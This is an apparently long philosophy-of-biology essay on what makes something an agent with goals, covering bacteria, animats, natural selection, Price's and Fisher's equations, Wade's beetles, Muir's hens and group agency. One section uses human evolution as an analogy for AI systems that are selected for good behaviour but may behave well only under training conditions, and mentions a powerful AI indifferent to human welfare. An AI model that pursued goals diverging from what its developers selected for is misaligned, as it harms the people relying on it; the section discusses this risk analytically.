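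The selected-effects view is useful for choosing between descriptions of a goal that fit the behaviour equally well. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) gives the standard example of a frog that snaps its tongue at any small black spot. The frog's goal could be described as catching black spots or catching flies. Its ancestors benefited from eating flies, not from catching spots as such, so under this view the spot carries information about flies. A thermostat has no such history to settle whether its goal concerns the temperature of the room or the position of its strip.

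On the organisational view, whether a cell is an agent depends on what it is doing now. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) require an agent to define its own individuality, to be an active source of its interactions with its surroundings, and to regulate that activity in relation to norms. *E. coli* seems to do all three. It builds the membrane that separates it from the water, powers its own swimming, and adjusts that swimming in a way that can go well or badly for its survival. The thermostat, by contrast, neither made its own case nor maintains it.

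In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) argue that the norms come from the way the parts of a living system maintain one another. The motors take the cell to sugar, and the sugar supplies the energy and material for making proteins, including those in the motors. A jammed motor is failing because the cell, and therefore the motor itself, depends on its turning. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) goes further and argues that goals take the place of equilibria in such systems. A ball reaches equilibrium when it comes to rest at the bottom of a valley, but a cell has to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings to remain alive.

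### A duplicate, a candle and a hurricane

The two views agree about almost every ordinary bacterium, because parts that helped past cells survive usually help present ones too. We need more unusual cases to choose between the views.

Suppose that lightning strikes a pond and its molecules happen to form an exact copy of a living *E. coli*. The copy swims towards sugar, feeds and repairs itself. No biologist could tell it from a cell with ancestors, but on the selected-effects view its receptors aren't for anything, and if its motors jam, nothing has malfunctioned. Millikan accepted a similar consequence, that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or intentions because it would have the wrong history. Millikan's answer to the objection about Harvey can also be used to defend this consequence, since the theory is not about what people would say of cases that never arise.

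That is a fair reply to the pond example, but there are less fanciful cases. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that it is unclear how to apply the selected-effects view to protocells, the simple precursors of cells, or to organisms that people design and synthesise. The view also oddly implies that the receptors of the duplicate's descendants would gain a function after enough generations of competition, even though they would work exactly as they did in the first cell.

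On the organisational view, the duplicate has norms as soon as it exists. This seems right. The view also distinguishes the duplicate, which starves if its motors jam, from the accidental heating circuit in the workshop, which had no standard of its own for what counts as a fault.

A candle flame is a harder case for the organisational view. Its heat melts wax, the wick draws the liquid up, and the wax vaporises and burns, producing more heat, so the flame keeps itself going for hours. The selected-effects view easily excludes the flame because it has no history of selection (one flame can light another, but the second doesn't inherit the first one's peculiarities). Mossio and colleagues try to exclude such cases by requiring a system to have distinct parts that maintain one another. Critics answer that a candle, examined closely, has such parts. Michael Faraday pointed out, for example,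 that the rising air drawn in by the flame cools the outer edge of the wax, leaving a rim that holds the pool of liquid fuel. The flame and this cup of wax therefore maintain each other. The critics conclude that the number of such parts depends on how an investigator chooses to describe the system.

The third condition of Barandiaran and colleagues is a better defence. As the wax runs out, the flame shrinks because it has less fuel, and nothing in it responds in a way that would bring it more. The same is true of a hurricane. Its winds evaporate water from a warm sea, and the heat released when the vapour condenses drives the winds. Over land it loses its fuel and dies, but it goes wherever larger winds carry it and does not turn away from the coast. A bacterium, by contrast, swims for longer when conditions are improving. But if this difference excludes the flame and the hurricane, self-maintenance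 is only part of what gives the bacterium a goal, and regulation accounts for much of it.

The organisational view also has trouble with living things that don't preserve themselves. In a developing hand, the cells between the fingers destroy themselves on cue, which doesn't seem to help maintain those cells. Selection explains this easily, since embryos whose cells did this grew up with useful hands. A defender can reply that the deaths help maintain the larger organisation the cells belong to, the embryo. Reproduction raises a similar problem, because it can greatly harm a parent and maintain only its offspring. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) responds by extending the organisational definition of function across generations. But the more an organisation is taken to include, the less clear it is whose survival sets the norm. Some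 critics object more fundamentally that treating persistence as the only good for a system is a value judgement, not a discovery about the system.

### Scrambling what a cell knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert turned the idea of a system that must act to survive into a measurement meant to work on any physical system, whatever its origin. Their method is to scramble the information a system has about its surroundings and see how much worse it survives.

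Information in the ordinary technical sense is only correlation. If x is the state of the system and y the state of its surroundings, the mutual information between them is

I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) p(y))]

where p(x, y) is the probability of finding the two states together, and the sum covers every pair. It is zero when x and y are independent. Scrambling replaces p(x, y) with p(x) p(y), which keeps the same systems and the same surroundings but shuffles which goes with which. One then lets time run on and compares

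value of information = V(unscrambled) − V(scrambled)

The *viability function*, V, measures how well the system has survived by the end. Kolchinsky and Wolpert set V to the negative of the system's entropy, so V is high when the system is reliably in one of a few states. They cite an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* makes a living cell, so a cell whose state is highly uncertain is almost certainly dead.

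If many rocks lying in different fields were swapped around, about as many would have crumbled to dust a year later as if they had been left in place. The information in a rock about its field therefore has almost no value to the rock. Similarly, a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm sea under cool air is about as likely to still exist an hour later as one left in place. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter is less likely to survive if it is moved to a different forest, because its memories no longer match the hiding places.

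A bacterium takes in information as it swims, so one has to scramble it continuously. If each cell's motors received signals from the receptors of a distant cell instead of its own, the cells would still run and tumble as often, but their long runs would no longer go towards sugar. Where sugar is scarce and patchy, more of them would starve.

Some of a system's information can be useless to it. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simplest model, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five places, with food in one of them. It starts with exact information about which one, and this amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But it can eat from one place away, so it doesn't matter which of the three middle places the food is in. All that matters is whether the food is at the left end, in the middle three or at the right end, and this takes

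(1/5) log₂ 5 + (3/5) log₂ (5/3) + (1/5) log₂ 5 ≈ 1.37 bits

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call these 1.37 bits *semantic information*, the smallest amount of information that preserves the system's viability. Scrambling the other 0.95 bits does not reduce viability.

*Semantic Information in MC* (Brand, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a simulated bacterium. It lived on a grid of 100 squares with a moving source of food. It lost a twentieth of its full weight at every step, regained a fifth when it landed on food, and died when its weight reached zero. It sensed up to nine nutrients in and around its square, tumbled when the count fell or was zero, and otherwise kept going. The study then limited how high the bacterium could count, running 20,000 simulations by default. Limits between four and eight made little difference to survival. Survival dropped markedly below four, though a limit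 of three was enough when food was scarcest.

A system can also use information in ways that harm it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a mutant that senses food and swims away from it. Scrambling its senses would make it live longer, so the value of its information is negative. The measure can therefore represent error, as any theory of norms must.

They suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. This definition is attractive because it puts the rock, the hurricane and the bacterium in the right order, and would score the duplicate in the pond as highly as any other *E. coli*. A thermostat has plenty of information about the room, but would last just as long without that information.

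The difficulty is that the result depends on choices someone has to make before measuring. In a broth with the same amount of sugar everywhere, scrambling a bacterium's senses would do it no harm, so the same cell would be an agent in one flask and not in another. The result also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we count a house's thermostat, boiler and water pipes as one system, scrambling the thermostat's readings in January could let the pipes freeze and burst, so by this measure the heated house is something of an agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the circumstances, timescales and boundaries that make the measure largest, but leave the details for later work.

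They also admit that the scientist chooses the viability function. Low entropy alone doesn't require a system to remain the same kind of thing, since a rhinoceros and a human both have it. They argue that almost any goal requires continued existence, so choosing a viability function is less arbitrary than inventing a goal for the system. *Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) removes the choice by measuring how much scrambling changes any aspect of a system's future, not just its survival. This makes the measure more general, but it no longer distinguishes what is good for the cell from what merely happens to it.

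### Two brains with the same score

Both the selected-effects and the organisational views assume that the cell is a single thing for which the sugar is good. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, asks what makes something a single thing. Animats are simulated creatures with tiny evolved brains. Blocks fell one at a time from the top of a small world, and an animat at the bottom could move left or right. It scored by catching blocks one unit wide and avoiding blocks three units wide. Each brain had at most two sensors, two motors and four internal elements, each of which was either on or off.

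Albantakis and colleagues evolved 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced animats with perfect scores. Each of these animats would seem to an observer to want the small blocks, but their brains were wired differently. In some, signals ran only from sensors to motors, while 6 of the 13 had feedback connections. Albantakis examines one in which the two inner elements acted on each other.

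Albantakis applied integrated information theory, which assigns a system a number, Φ (phi), that roughly measures how much of the constraint between its parts would be lost if the system were cut in two at its weakest point. A one-way network has a Φ of zero, because some part of it is always unaffected by the rest. Albantakis concludes that such a brain is a "cascade of switches" and that any border around it is drawn by the observer. The two linked elements in the other brain have a Φ above zero, so they form an entity with a border of its own. The two brains did equally well at the task, so behaviour alone could not have revealed this difference.

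This is a strong argument against inferring goals directly from success, since goals have to belong to something. It is weaker as a test of whether a system has goals. Albantakis does not claim that the integrated animat has goals, and thinks that having goals of its own would require an enormous number of mechanisms. Integrated information theory is also disputed, and a critic could reply that making two switches affect each other hardly makes them more of a self.

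The other accounts divide the animats differently. Both brains evolved because they caught small blocks, so on the selected-effects view both are for catching them. On the organisational view neither brain has a norm of its own, because no animat has to eat or repair itself, and the experimenter decides which ones reproduce. In *E. coli*, the path from the receptors to the motors runs mainly one way, and *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024) relies on this to calculate how much information can reach the motors. If the cell were only its swimming system, it might look much like the cascade of switches. The cell's parts form a whole because the food it reaches goes into rebuilding all of them.

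### Whether staying alive is enough

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that even this does not make a system an agent. They distinguish four conditions that other writers often conflate. A system is *autonomous* if it regenerates the structures that make it up, and *goal-directed* if it maintains the conditions it needs to survive. *Agency* begins when such a system adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what might happen. *Open-endedness* is the further capacity to change the range of possible futures instead of only moving within it.

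On this account, a protocell that merely kept itself going would have a goal but would not be an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues, however, treat very simple protocells as a model case of agency. The dispute is partly about what the word "agent" means, but anticipation also makes a practical difference, because a system that only reacts can't act until trouble has started, and sometimes that is too late.

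It is not obvious whether *E. coli* meets this condition. When the sugar has been increasing, the cell extends its run, in effect predicting that the increase will continue. The prediction is often right, because a cell takes several seconds to lose its heading as water molecules knock it about. But the cell always makes the same prediction, and nothing in its four-second comparison represents alternative futures. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that a self-producing system whose processes run at different speeds has a primitive kind of anticipation. The fast response of the receptors and the slow record in their methyl groups might be an example. If so, the bacterium meets the condition, but the condition excludes fewer living things than it first seemed to.

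Anticipation isn't sufficient either. A heating system that reads the weather forecast and warms the house before a cold front arrives anticipates much better than a bacterium, but does nothing to maintain itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson require both anticipation and self-maintenance, and they hope to make this testable by specifying what an experimenter should be able to observe in each case.

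The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is far more inclusive. It concerns anything that persists, in the sense that it keeps to a limited range of states while a boundary separates it from its surroundings. The principle holds that we can describe any such thing as minimising a quantity called free energy:

F = −log₂ p(s) + D

Here s is what reaches the thing through its boundary, and p(s) is how probable that is for a thing of its kind. The first term is called *surprise*, though it need not involve any feeling. If we read the thing's inner state as a guess about what caused s, D measures how far that guess is from the best possible one, and it is never negative. Suppose a kind of cell has sugar at its receptors 99% of the time. Finding no sugar then has a surprise of about 6.6 bits, and finding some has a surprise close to zero. The cell must stay near sugar to keep its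 average surprise low, so swimming up the gradient looks like acting to confirm an expectation.

This formula elegantly connects perception, action and survival, but it also fits many other things. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all allow such a description, and that it doesn't identify which of them produce their own boundaries and depend on doing so. It is also doubtful that the formula can supply a norm. A thing "expects" whatever is usual for its kind, so if most cells of some kind were starving, starvation would be unsurprising but still bad for them.

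Defenders often reply that the principle was never meant to pick out agents, and compare it with the principle of stationary action in physics. That answers the charge that it is false, but obeying such a principle doesn't show that a system has goals, since a thrown stone obeys the principle of stationary action too.

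## Natural selection and what it is said to want

Natural selection produced the receptors that lead *E. coli* to food. People often describe selection as if it had a plan, saying that evolution gave the cell its sensors or that it wants animals to breed. People find it easier to believe that selection has a plan than that gravity does, because the results of selection look designed.

Selection requires that the members of a population differ, that their offspring resemble them, and that some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave. Suppose that four female rabbits can run at 10, 11, 12 and 13 metres a second. Foxes catch the slower ones sooner, so the four leave 1, 1, 2 and 4 daughters, each exactly as fast as her mother. The average speed rises from 11.5 metres a second among the mothers to 12.125 among the daughters, although no individual rabbit gets faster and nothing,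 including the foxes, is trying to make rabbits faster.

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that describes any change of this kind. Let z be the trait (here, speed) and w an individual's number of offspring, and let a bar over a letter stand for the population's average. Then

change in z̄ due to selection = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄

The covariance, Cov, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average of the product wz, minus the average of w times the average of z. For the rabbits this is 24.25 − 2 × 11.5 = 1.25. Dividing by the average number of daughters, 2, gives 0.625, the rise in average speed from 11.5 to 12.125. The full equation has a second term, E(wΔz) ÷ w̄, for differences between parents and their offspring. If every daughter ran half a metre a second slower than her mother, this term would be −0.5, and the average speed would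 rise by only 0.125.

Nothing in the equation refers to a state that the population is heading for. The selection term depends on how many offspring each individual has had, relative to the population average. If every rabbit had twice as many daughters, the covariance and the average would both double, and the change in speed would be the same. A growing population and one that is dying out can therefore undergo the same selection.

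If the foxes keep hunting the same way, nearly all the rabbits will eventually run at 13 metres a second, and this will happen again if someone releases slow rabbits into the field. The rabbits and foxes together therefore seem to be an optimising system in Flint's sense. But it is less clear what, if anything, selection maximises.

### Fisher's theorem and a population that gets worse

The obvious candidate is fitness, which in the simplest cases is just the number of offspring, w. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which seems to support this answer. A simple version follows from Price's equation if we take fitness itself as the trait and put w in place of z:

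change in w̄ due to selection = Cov(w, w) ÷ w̄ = Var(w) ÷ w̄

Var, the variance, measures how much individuals differ from one another, and it is never negative. Selection's own contribution to average fitness is therefore never negative either, and it is zero only when everyone is equally fit. (This version assumes that offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly. Fisher's theorem uses only the part of the variance that comes from the separate effects of genes added together.)

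Fisher's fundamental theorem gives the change in average fitness that would occur if each type of individual went on having as many offspring as before. It does not show that average fitness goes up, because how many offspring an animal has depends on its surroundings, which include the other animals. Fisher knew this, and counted the rest of the change in average fitness as a change in the environment.

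A standard example from game theory, the prisoner's dilemma, shows how large the rest can be. Suppose that the animals in a large population meet once in pairs, at random. If both cooperate, each leaves 3 offspring, and if both defect, each leaves 1. If only one of them defects, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator none. Offspring behave as their parent did. When a share p of the population cooperates, the average numbers of offspring are

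cooperators: 3p

defectors: 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

everyone: 1 + 3p − p²

A defector does better than a cooperator whatever p is, so defectors spread. As they do, the average number of offspring per animal falls from 3, when all the animals cooperate and the population triples each generation, to 1, when none cooperate and the population only replaces itself. If 1% of the animals defect at the start, fewer than 1% still cooperate after thirteen generations.

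Fisher's theorem remains true throughout this decline. When half the animals cooperate, cooperators leave 1.5 offspring on average and defectors leave 3, so the mean is 2.25 and the variance is 0.5625. The theorem gives a rise of 0.5625 ÷ 2.25 = 0.25. Defectors make up two thirds of the next generation, and if the two types still left 1.5 and 3 offspring, the mean would rise to 2.5. But there are now fewer cooperators to exploit. Defectors leave only about 2.33 offspring and cooperators 1, so the mean falls to about 1.89.

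Something similar has happened to real hens. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14* describes how William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, tried two ways to increase egg production. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, production fell. The best layers were the hens that kept their cage-mates from laying, and after six generations the birds were plucking and killing one another. When he instead bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, production rose by 160% in six generations.

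Who meets whom can even reverse the direction of selection. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma stay the same, but each animal meets only its identical twin. Cooperators then always leave 3 offspring and defectors always leave 1, so cooperation spreads and the average rises towards 3. Anyone using these two populations to infer what selection wants would have to conclude that it wants defection in one and cooperation in the other.

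Biologists account for relatives with *inclusive fitness*, which also counts an individual's effects on the reproduction of its kin, weighted by how closely they are related. For example, if an animal gives up one unit of resources to provide a full brother with three, the brother's gain counts as 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units, because he shares about half of the animal's genes. This is more than the animal gave up, so genes for the behavior can spread.

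The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, argues that Fisher's theorem matters because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and maximising its fitness as the agent's aim. He agrees with Okasha that the theorem gives no firm basis for expecting evolution to produce perfect adaptation, but thinks its critics have missed its point. If relatives interact, a modified version of the theorem makes the aim inclusive fitness. A further version allows a whole group to count as an agent, but only when selection within the group is negligible, as in a group of clones.

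The prisoner's dilemma partly supports Gardner. Defecting gives each animal more offspring whatever its partner does, so it looks like the choice of an agent that cares only about its own fitness, and nothing in the example looks like an agent that cares about the average. But the theorem only relates a change in a mean to a variance, so someone has to add the idea that the organism is an agent. Okasha replied that Gardner is "guilty of reading his own agenda into Fisher", which Veit (2021) quotes with approval in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*.

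### Treating organisms as agents, and treating selection as one

Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* distinguishes two easily confused kinds of agential thinking, as Robert A. Wilson explains in a review. Type 1 treats the things that evolve as agents, as when a biologist says that a cactus grows spines because it wants to keep animals from eating it. Type 2 treats the process of selection as an agent, as when someone says that nature chose the spiny cacti and discarded the rest. Okasha concludes that type 1 thinking is often justified, but that type 2 often goes too far and causes confusion.

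Describing an organism as if it wanted things is justified by what Okasha calls unity of purpose, which means that the organism's traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. A cactus's roots, spines and flowers do different jobs, but they all help it to survive and reproduce. A biologist can therefore ask what a cactus "would want" in a drier desert and make a sensible guess about how its roots will evolve, without assuming that it has desires.

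Organisms sometimes lack unity of purpose. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome with genes that destroy the sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer working sperm than others, which is bad for the fly but good for that X chromosome, because every surviving sperm carries it. Okasha also describes an ant infected with a liver fluke, a parasite that needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it. In both cases, a biologist who treats the animal as a single agent pursuing its own fitness will misunderstand what it is doing.

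Wilson thinks this test settles less than Okasha hopes. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) make the plant male-sterile, because the plant passes on its mitochondria only through its seeds. Okasha would describe this as a goal of those genes and not of the plant. Wilson replies that one could just as well say the plant puts up with the sterility, just as people live with conflicting wishes without ceasing to be agents. This is a fair point about the borderline, but the claim that the plant "tolerates" whatever its mitochondria do would fit any outcome, whereas Okasha's description at least predicts that genes elsewhere in the plant should evolve to restore its pollen.

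Gardner complains that Okasha asks the wrong question. Scientists constantly use descriptions they know to be false, such as perfectly straight lines and rabbit populations that include fractions of a rabbit. Gardner judges a description by whether it leads to testable predictions. People are good at solving problems about agents with goals, even when they find the same problems very hard in another form. A biologist also cannot speak of the best value for a trait without having in mind what it is best for. Speaking this way doesn't require believing that the trait has reached that value.

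This is convincing as a defence of a working method. Because it defends as-if descriptions, it does not conflict with Okasha's view that a honeybee that eats another worker's eggs doesn't really want anything. It also doesn't support treating selection itself as an agent, since the agents in Gardner's examples are organisms, groups and genes.

Okasha objects to that habit on the grounds that the products of evolution can be goal-directed even though the process is not, just as a factory that makes thermostats need not be at any particular temperature. He also concludes, according to Wilson, that no theory justifies the general claim that selection maximises fitness, because the models in which it does so rely on assumptions that often fail. Biologists therefore need evidence from the organism itself before they call one of its traits the best available. Veit agrees that talk of selection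 as an agent is "probably more harmful than useful", though it may help beginners, and notes that Darwin was already uneasy about talking this way himself. The philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended such talk.

### A designer with no mind

Foxes seem well designed to catch rabbits, and rabbits to escape foxes. In *An Alien God*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky uses this conflict to show the problem with imagining a single designer. Nobody building a toaster would include one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it away. The conflict makes sense if there is no single designer, because genes become more or less common separately within each breeding population of foxes or rabbits. There are therefore as many "evolutions" as there are breeding populations.

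Yudkowsky still thinks that selection designs things, and that theologians who inferred a designer from the complexity of animals were closer to the truth than people who thought mice arose spontaneously from straw and dirty shirts. Although mutations occur at random, their effects on reproduction influence which ones spread. He traces all the apparent purpose in living things to a correlation between organisms' genes and how often they reproduce, the same quantity that appears in Price's selection term. Even a weak correlation can produce an eye over millions of years.

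Evolved bodies have flaws that a mind would have avoided. In the human eye, the light-sensitive cells are at the back of the retina and the nerves run across the front, so the nerves have to pass through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. Some other animals have retinas the right way round. An engineer could turn the cells round and reroute the nerves in a single revision, but no single mutation does both, and an animal with only half of the change would be blind. An engineer might also have made fatty food taste good only to people who needed it. Calories were consistently scarce for our ancestors, so genes for liking fatty food spread, and many people still like it even when they have eaten too much.

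These examples are also evidence that selection isn't a general maximiser, even where animals don't affect one another's fitness. Selection can only build on existing variants that do well now, so it can get stuck, like the ball on rough ground that stops in the first hollow. But a population has far more ways out than a ball has.

Yudkowsky compares natural selection to "water flowing downhill, and equally benevolent". The comparison is right that selection isn't benevolent. A painless death for a starving old elephant would not have reduced its reproduction, but selection involves no agent who could have chosen to provide one. The comparison is less useful for explaining design, because water running down a hillside for a million years carves a valley but never makes anything like a retina. Inheritance accounts for the difference, since it lets each generation start with the traits that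 helped the previous one survive and reproduce.

A commenter on another of Yudkowsky's essays argued that if we refuse to say that evolution thinks, we should probably also refuse to say that it wants, because wanting is just as human a notion. Yudkowsky calls selection an "optimization process", which avoids the problem by not mentioning wants. But the language of wanting is hard to avoid for long, and that essay also refers to natural selection's "own purposes".

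### Wade's beetles

The main example in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a mistaken prediction. Before about 1966, several biologists, including V. C. Wynne-Edwards, believed that predators limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. They reasoned that groups of foxes that restrained themselves would survive and send out colonists to replace groups that had eaten all their rabbits. But a fox that breeds freely in a restrained group leaves more offspring than its neighbours. For restraint to spread, selection between groups would have to outweigh this advantage within them, and Yudkowsky reports that this proved very nearly impossible mathematically.

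Yudkowsky thinks these biologists had asked themselves what they would do. Members of a tribe running short of food might agree to have fewer children. It would not occur to them to have as many as possible and then eat one another's daughters, because people look for solutions among those they find acceptable. Natural selection isn't limited in this way, but the biologists then found reasons why it should arrive at the solution they liked.

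To show how different the real result could be, the essay cites an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade on flour beetles, which live in flour and sometimes eat their own species' eggs and young. Wade kept the beetles in many separate groups. He started each new generation of groups from the largest groups in one treatment and from the smallest in another, and used a third treatment as a control. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds of selection, groups averaged 178 beetles in the first treatment and 20 in the second.

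Wade's experiment shows that selection between groups can work, at least in a laboratory. It also shows that selection passes Flint's test of retargetability better than flowing water does. Wade changed only the rule for choosing groups, and the same process of breeding and inheritance took the beetles in opposite directions. But Wade set the target in each case, and nobody sets one for a wild population of beetles.

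According to Yudkowsky, the beetles in the small groups had evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", and "of course" selection for small groups would produce this instead of restraint. Carlsmith could not find this result in the paper Yudkowsky cites. In the paper's table of averages, adult beetles selected for small groups cannibalized both eggs and larvae at lower rates than the control beetles, and at about the same rates as beetles selected for large groups. Carlsmith saw nothing about female larvae and wondered whether the claim came from a different paper.

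Wade's paper explains part of the puzzle. A population can become small in many ways, and the averages combine populations that had become small in different ways. Some did have more cannibalism than the controls. In others, the beetles took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. Wade measured nine traits, and the small-group populations differed significantly from one another in five of them.

Yudkowsky's account is right that cannibalism evolved in some of the groups but wrong to present it as the general result. Laying fewer eggs is also fairly close to the restraint that the earlier biologists had predicted. This doesn't vindicate them, because Wade did the selecting, under conditions that Yudkowsky thinks almost never occur in nature, but it undermines the "of course". Someone who expects selection to be gruesome can misjudge it as easily as someone who expects it to be kind, because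 both base their predictions on a character they have given it. It is safer to list the heritable traits that could make a group smaller and check which of them the beetles have.

The rest of the diagnosis doesn't depend on the beetles. Muir's hens would have been a better example for Yudkowsky, because anyone who thinks of selection as a sensible farmer will wrongly expect breeding from the best layers to produce more eggs.

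### Whether people have let evolution down

People who write about the dangers of AI often use human beings as a warning. They say that evolution selected our ancestors only for passing on their genes. If people cared about this, those in rich countries would have very large families, but they use contraception and spend money on pets and furniture. Selection gave people urges, such as hunger and lust, that led to children in the conditions of the distant past, and people have since learned to satisfy these urges without having children. These writers conclude that if developers make an AI system by discarding the versions that behave badly, what remains may behave well only while conditions stay the same.

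Others reply that humans are one of evolution's great successes. The human population has grown from a few million before farming began to more than eight billion now. On this view, people who use contraception are a minor exception, and humans are about as well aligned with evolution as a species could be because there are so many copies of their genes.

In one online exchange, a sceptic asked a defender of this reply whether it would count as success if a single, immensely powerful AI cared about human welfare only as much as a random person cares about having as many descendants as possible. The defender said no, but expected that there would be many AI systems, each slightly on humanity's side, whose other aims would cancel out. So even if the human species has been a success, that is little comfort to anyone who has to depend on one individual.

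Population growth is also not evidence that humans have done what selection is "for", because population size is not part of a description of how selection works. As the rabbit example showed, doubling everyone's offspring makes no difference to Price's selection term. Selection can favour individuals that are driving their own group to extinction, provided that they leave more offspring than their neighbours. In the prisoner's dilemma, the defectors spread while the population stopped growing. The existence of eight billion people is evidence that humans have been good at surviving and feeding their young.

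Another way to defend the human record is to broaden the goal. Perhaps natural selection in the widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and the rocks at the bottom of a mountain, and humanity might well spread to other stars and last a very long time. But it is hard to fail at a goal this broad. A critic pointed out that a burnt-out universe in which nothing happens would persist best of all, so any process that led there would also be aligned with selection.

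These disagreements are difficult to settle because the history of who reproduced fits more than one goal. Until now, success in animal evolution has always meant more copies of genes made of DNA. If our descendants replaced their DNA with another material that stored the same information, one person could say that they had failed completely at evolution's task and another that they had succeeded. Nobody can say which goal is evolution's in the way that a householder can say whether a thermostat is there to warm the room or only the air around its sensor.

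Fitness is a measure used to describe selection, not a goal that selection pursues. A river carries small pebbles further than large ones, so the stones in its bed tend to get smaller downstream. Size predicts how far a pebble travels, and one could calculate the covariance between the two, but nobody would say that the river wants small pebbles. Similarly, fitness is a count of offspring that biologists use to describe which traits are spreading. Selection differs from the river in that its results accumulate from one generation to the next. This explains why they look designed, but it doesn't make fitness a goal.

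A gene can spread even if the animals that carry it don't care how many descendants they have. For most of history, genes that made their bearers enjoy sex could spread without giving anyone a wish for descendants, and they did. Contraception has changed which traits go with having more children, but it hasn't stopped selection. If a wish for children, as distinct from a wish for sex, is partly heritable, it should now be spreading faster than it did when most people had little choice about having children.

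Some people conclude that nobody can be misaligned with evolution, because it is only something that happens. This seems right for misalignment in aim and in effect, since both require a conflict with somebody's values, and evolution has none. On the selected-effects view, sexual desire may have the function of producing children, but a person who uses contraception need not share that purpose.

Conversely, evolution can be misaligned in effect with people, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics that used to kill them.

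The warning about AI depends on someone selecting for one thing and getting another, not on evolution having had a goal that humans failed to meet. AI developers, unlike evolution, intend a particular result, so Muir's hens are a closer parallel than humanity. The breeder wanted eggs and selected the best layers, but got hens that attacked one another. This comparison is also more hopeful, because breeding from whole cages instead of single hens solved the problem within six generations.

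## Markets, firms and other processes made of people

Muir's hens were a group only because somebody had put them in the same cage. People form groups on purpose, and they talk about those groups much as they talk about a person, saying that a court believes a witness or that a company wants a new factory. They also say that the bond market wants lower government spending. The members of all these groups have goals, but it is unclear whether the groups have any of their own.

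### A court that disagrees with its judges

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency. The first, which any agent needs, is purposive flexibility, meaning that the group acts for its goals and adjusts what it does to the circumstances. The members must also accept this, authorise a voice that speaks for the group, and construct what that voice says. The group must also be able to make commitments that others can hold it to. A village choir that elects a secretary, books a hall and pays the bill seems to qualify.

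Pettit argues in *Groups with Minds of their Own* that a group's opinions can't always be just those of most of its members, because of a paradox called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. The builder is liable only if there was a valid contract and the builder broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Builder liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
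| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority opinions contradict one another. If the court votes only on liability, it finds the builder not liable, even though a majority rejects each possible reason for that verdict. If it instead votes on the two premises and accepts what follows from them, it finds the builder liable, although two of its three judges think the builder isn't.

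The dilemma can easily arise. If each judge were equally likely to answer yes or no to each premise, it would occur in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9%. As the panel grows, the figure approaches 25%. If liability depended on three conditions and each judge rejected a different one, the court could reach a verdict that none of its judges believed.

The same thing happens to groups that decide one question at a time. A housing co-operative may vote in January to freeze its fees and in March to repair the roof. By June it can't afford the gardener, even if most members would vote to keep him. Someone has to point this out, and the members have to treat their earlier votes as binding. You can predict what such a group will do better by working out what follows from its earlier decisions than by polling its members, which is a good reason to take Dennett's intentional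 stance towards the group itself.

Critics reply that the members may not answer honestly. Judge B thinks the contract was valid but doesn't want the builder to pay. B can help the builder avoid liability by voting that there was no valid contract. An observer who knew what B wanted would then predict the verdict better than one who treated the court as a single reasoner. This is a weakness in groups whose members care more about results than reasons. But the court's procedure still explains why B had to misreport a view about the contract to get that result.

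### What the bond market wants

The bond market seems to lack most of what Pettit requires of an agent, although people often speak of it as one. Suppose a government bond pays £5 a year for ever. Someone who buys it for £100 earns 5%. If investors start to fear inflation and sell, the price may fall to £80. A new buyer then earns 6.25%, and the government will have to offer about as much on its next loan. Each investor was trying to avoid a loss, but newspapers report that the market has punished the government. Nobody formed a judgement on the market's behalf or could promise the finance minister that the market would lend at 5% in return for a smaller deficit.

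Some accounts of agency count markets as agents. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker appeals to theorems on which a system acts like an agent if nobody can pump resources out of it. A person who pays a penny to swap tea for coffee, a second penny to swap coffee for juice and a third penny to swap juice for tea ends up with the same tea and three pennies fewer. Markets tend not to allow this kind of pumping. If a bond costs £80 in London and £81 in New York, traders will buy it in London and sell it in New York until the gap closes.

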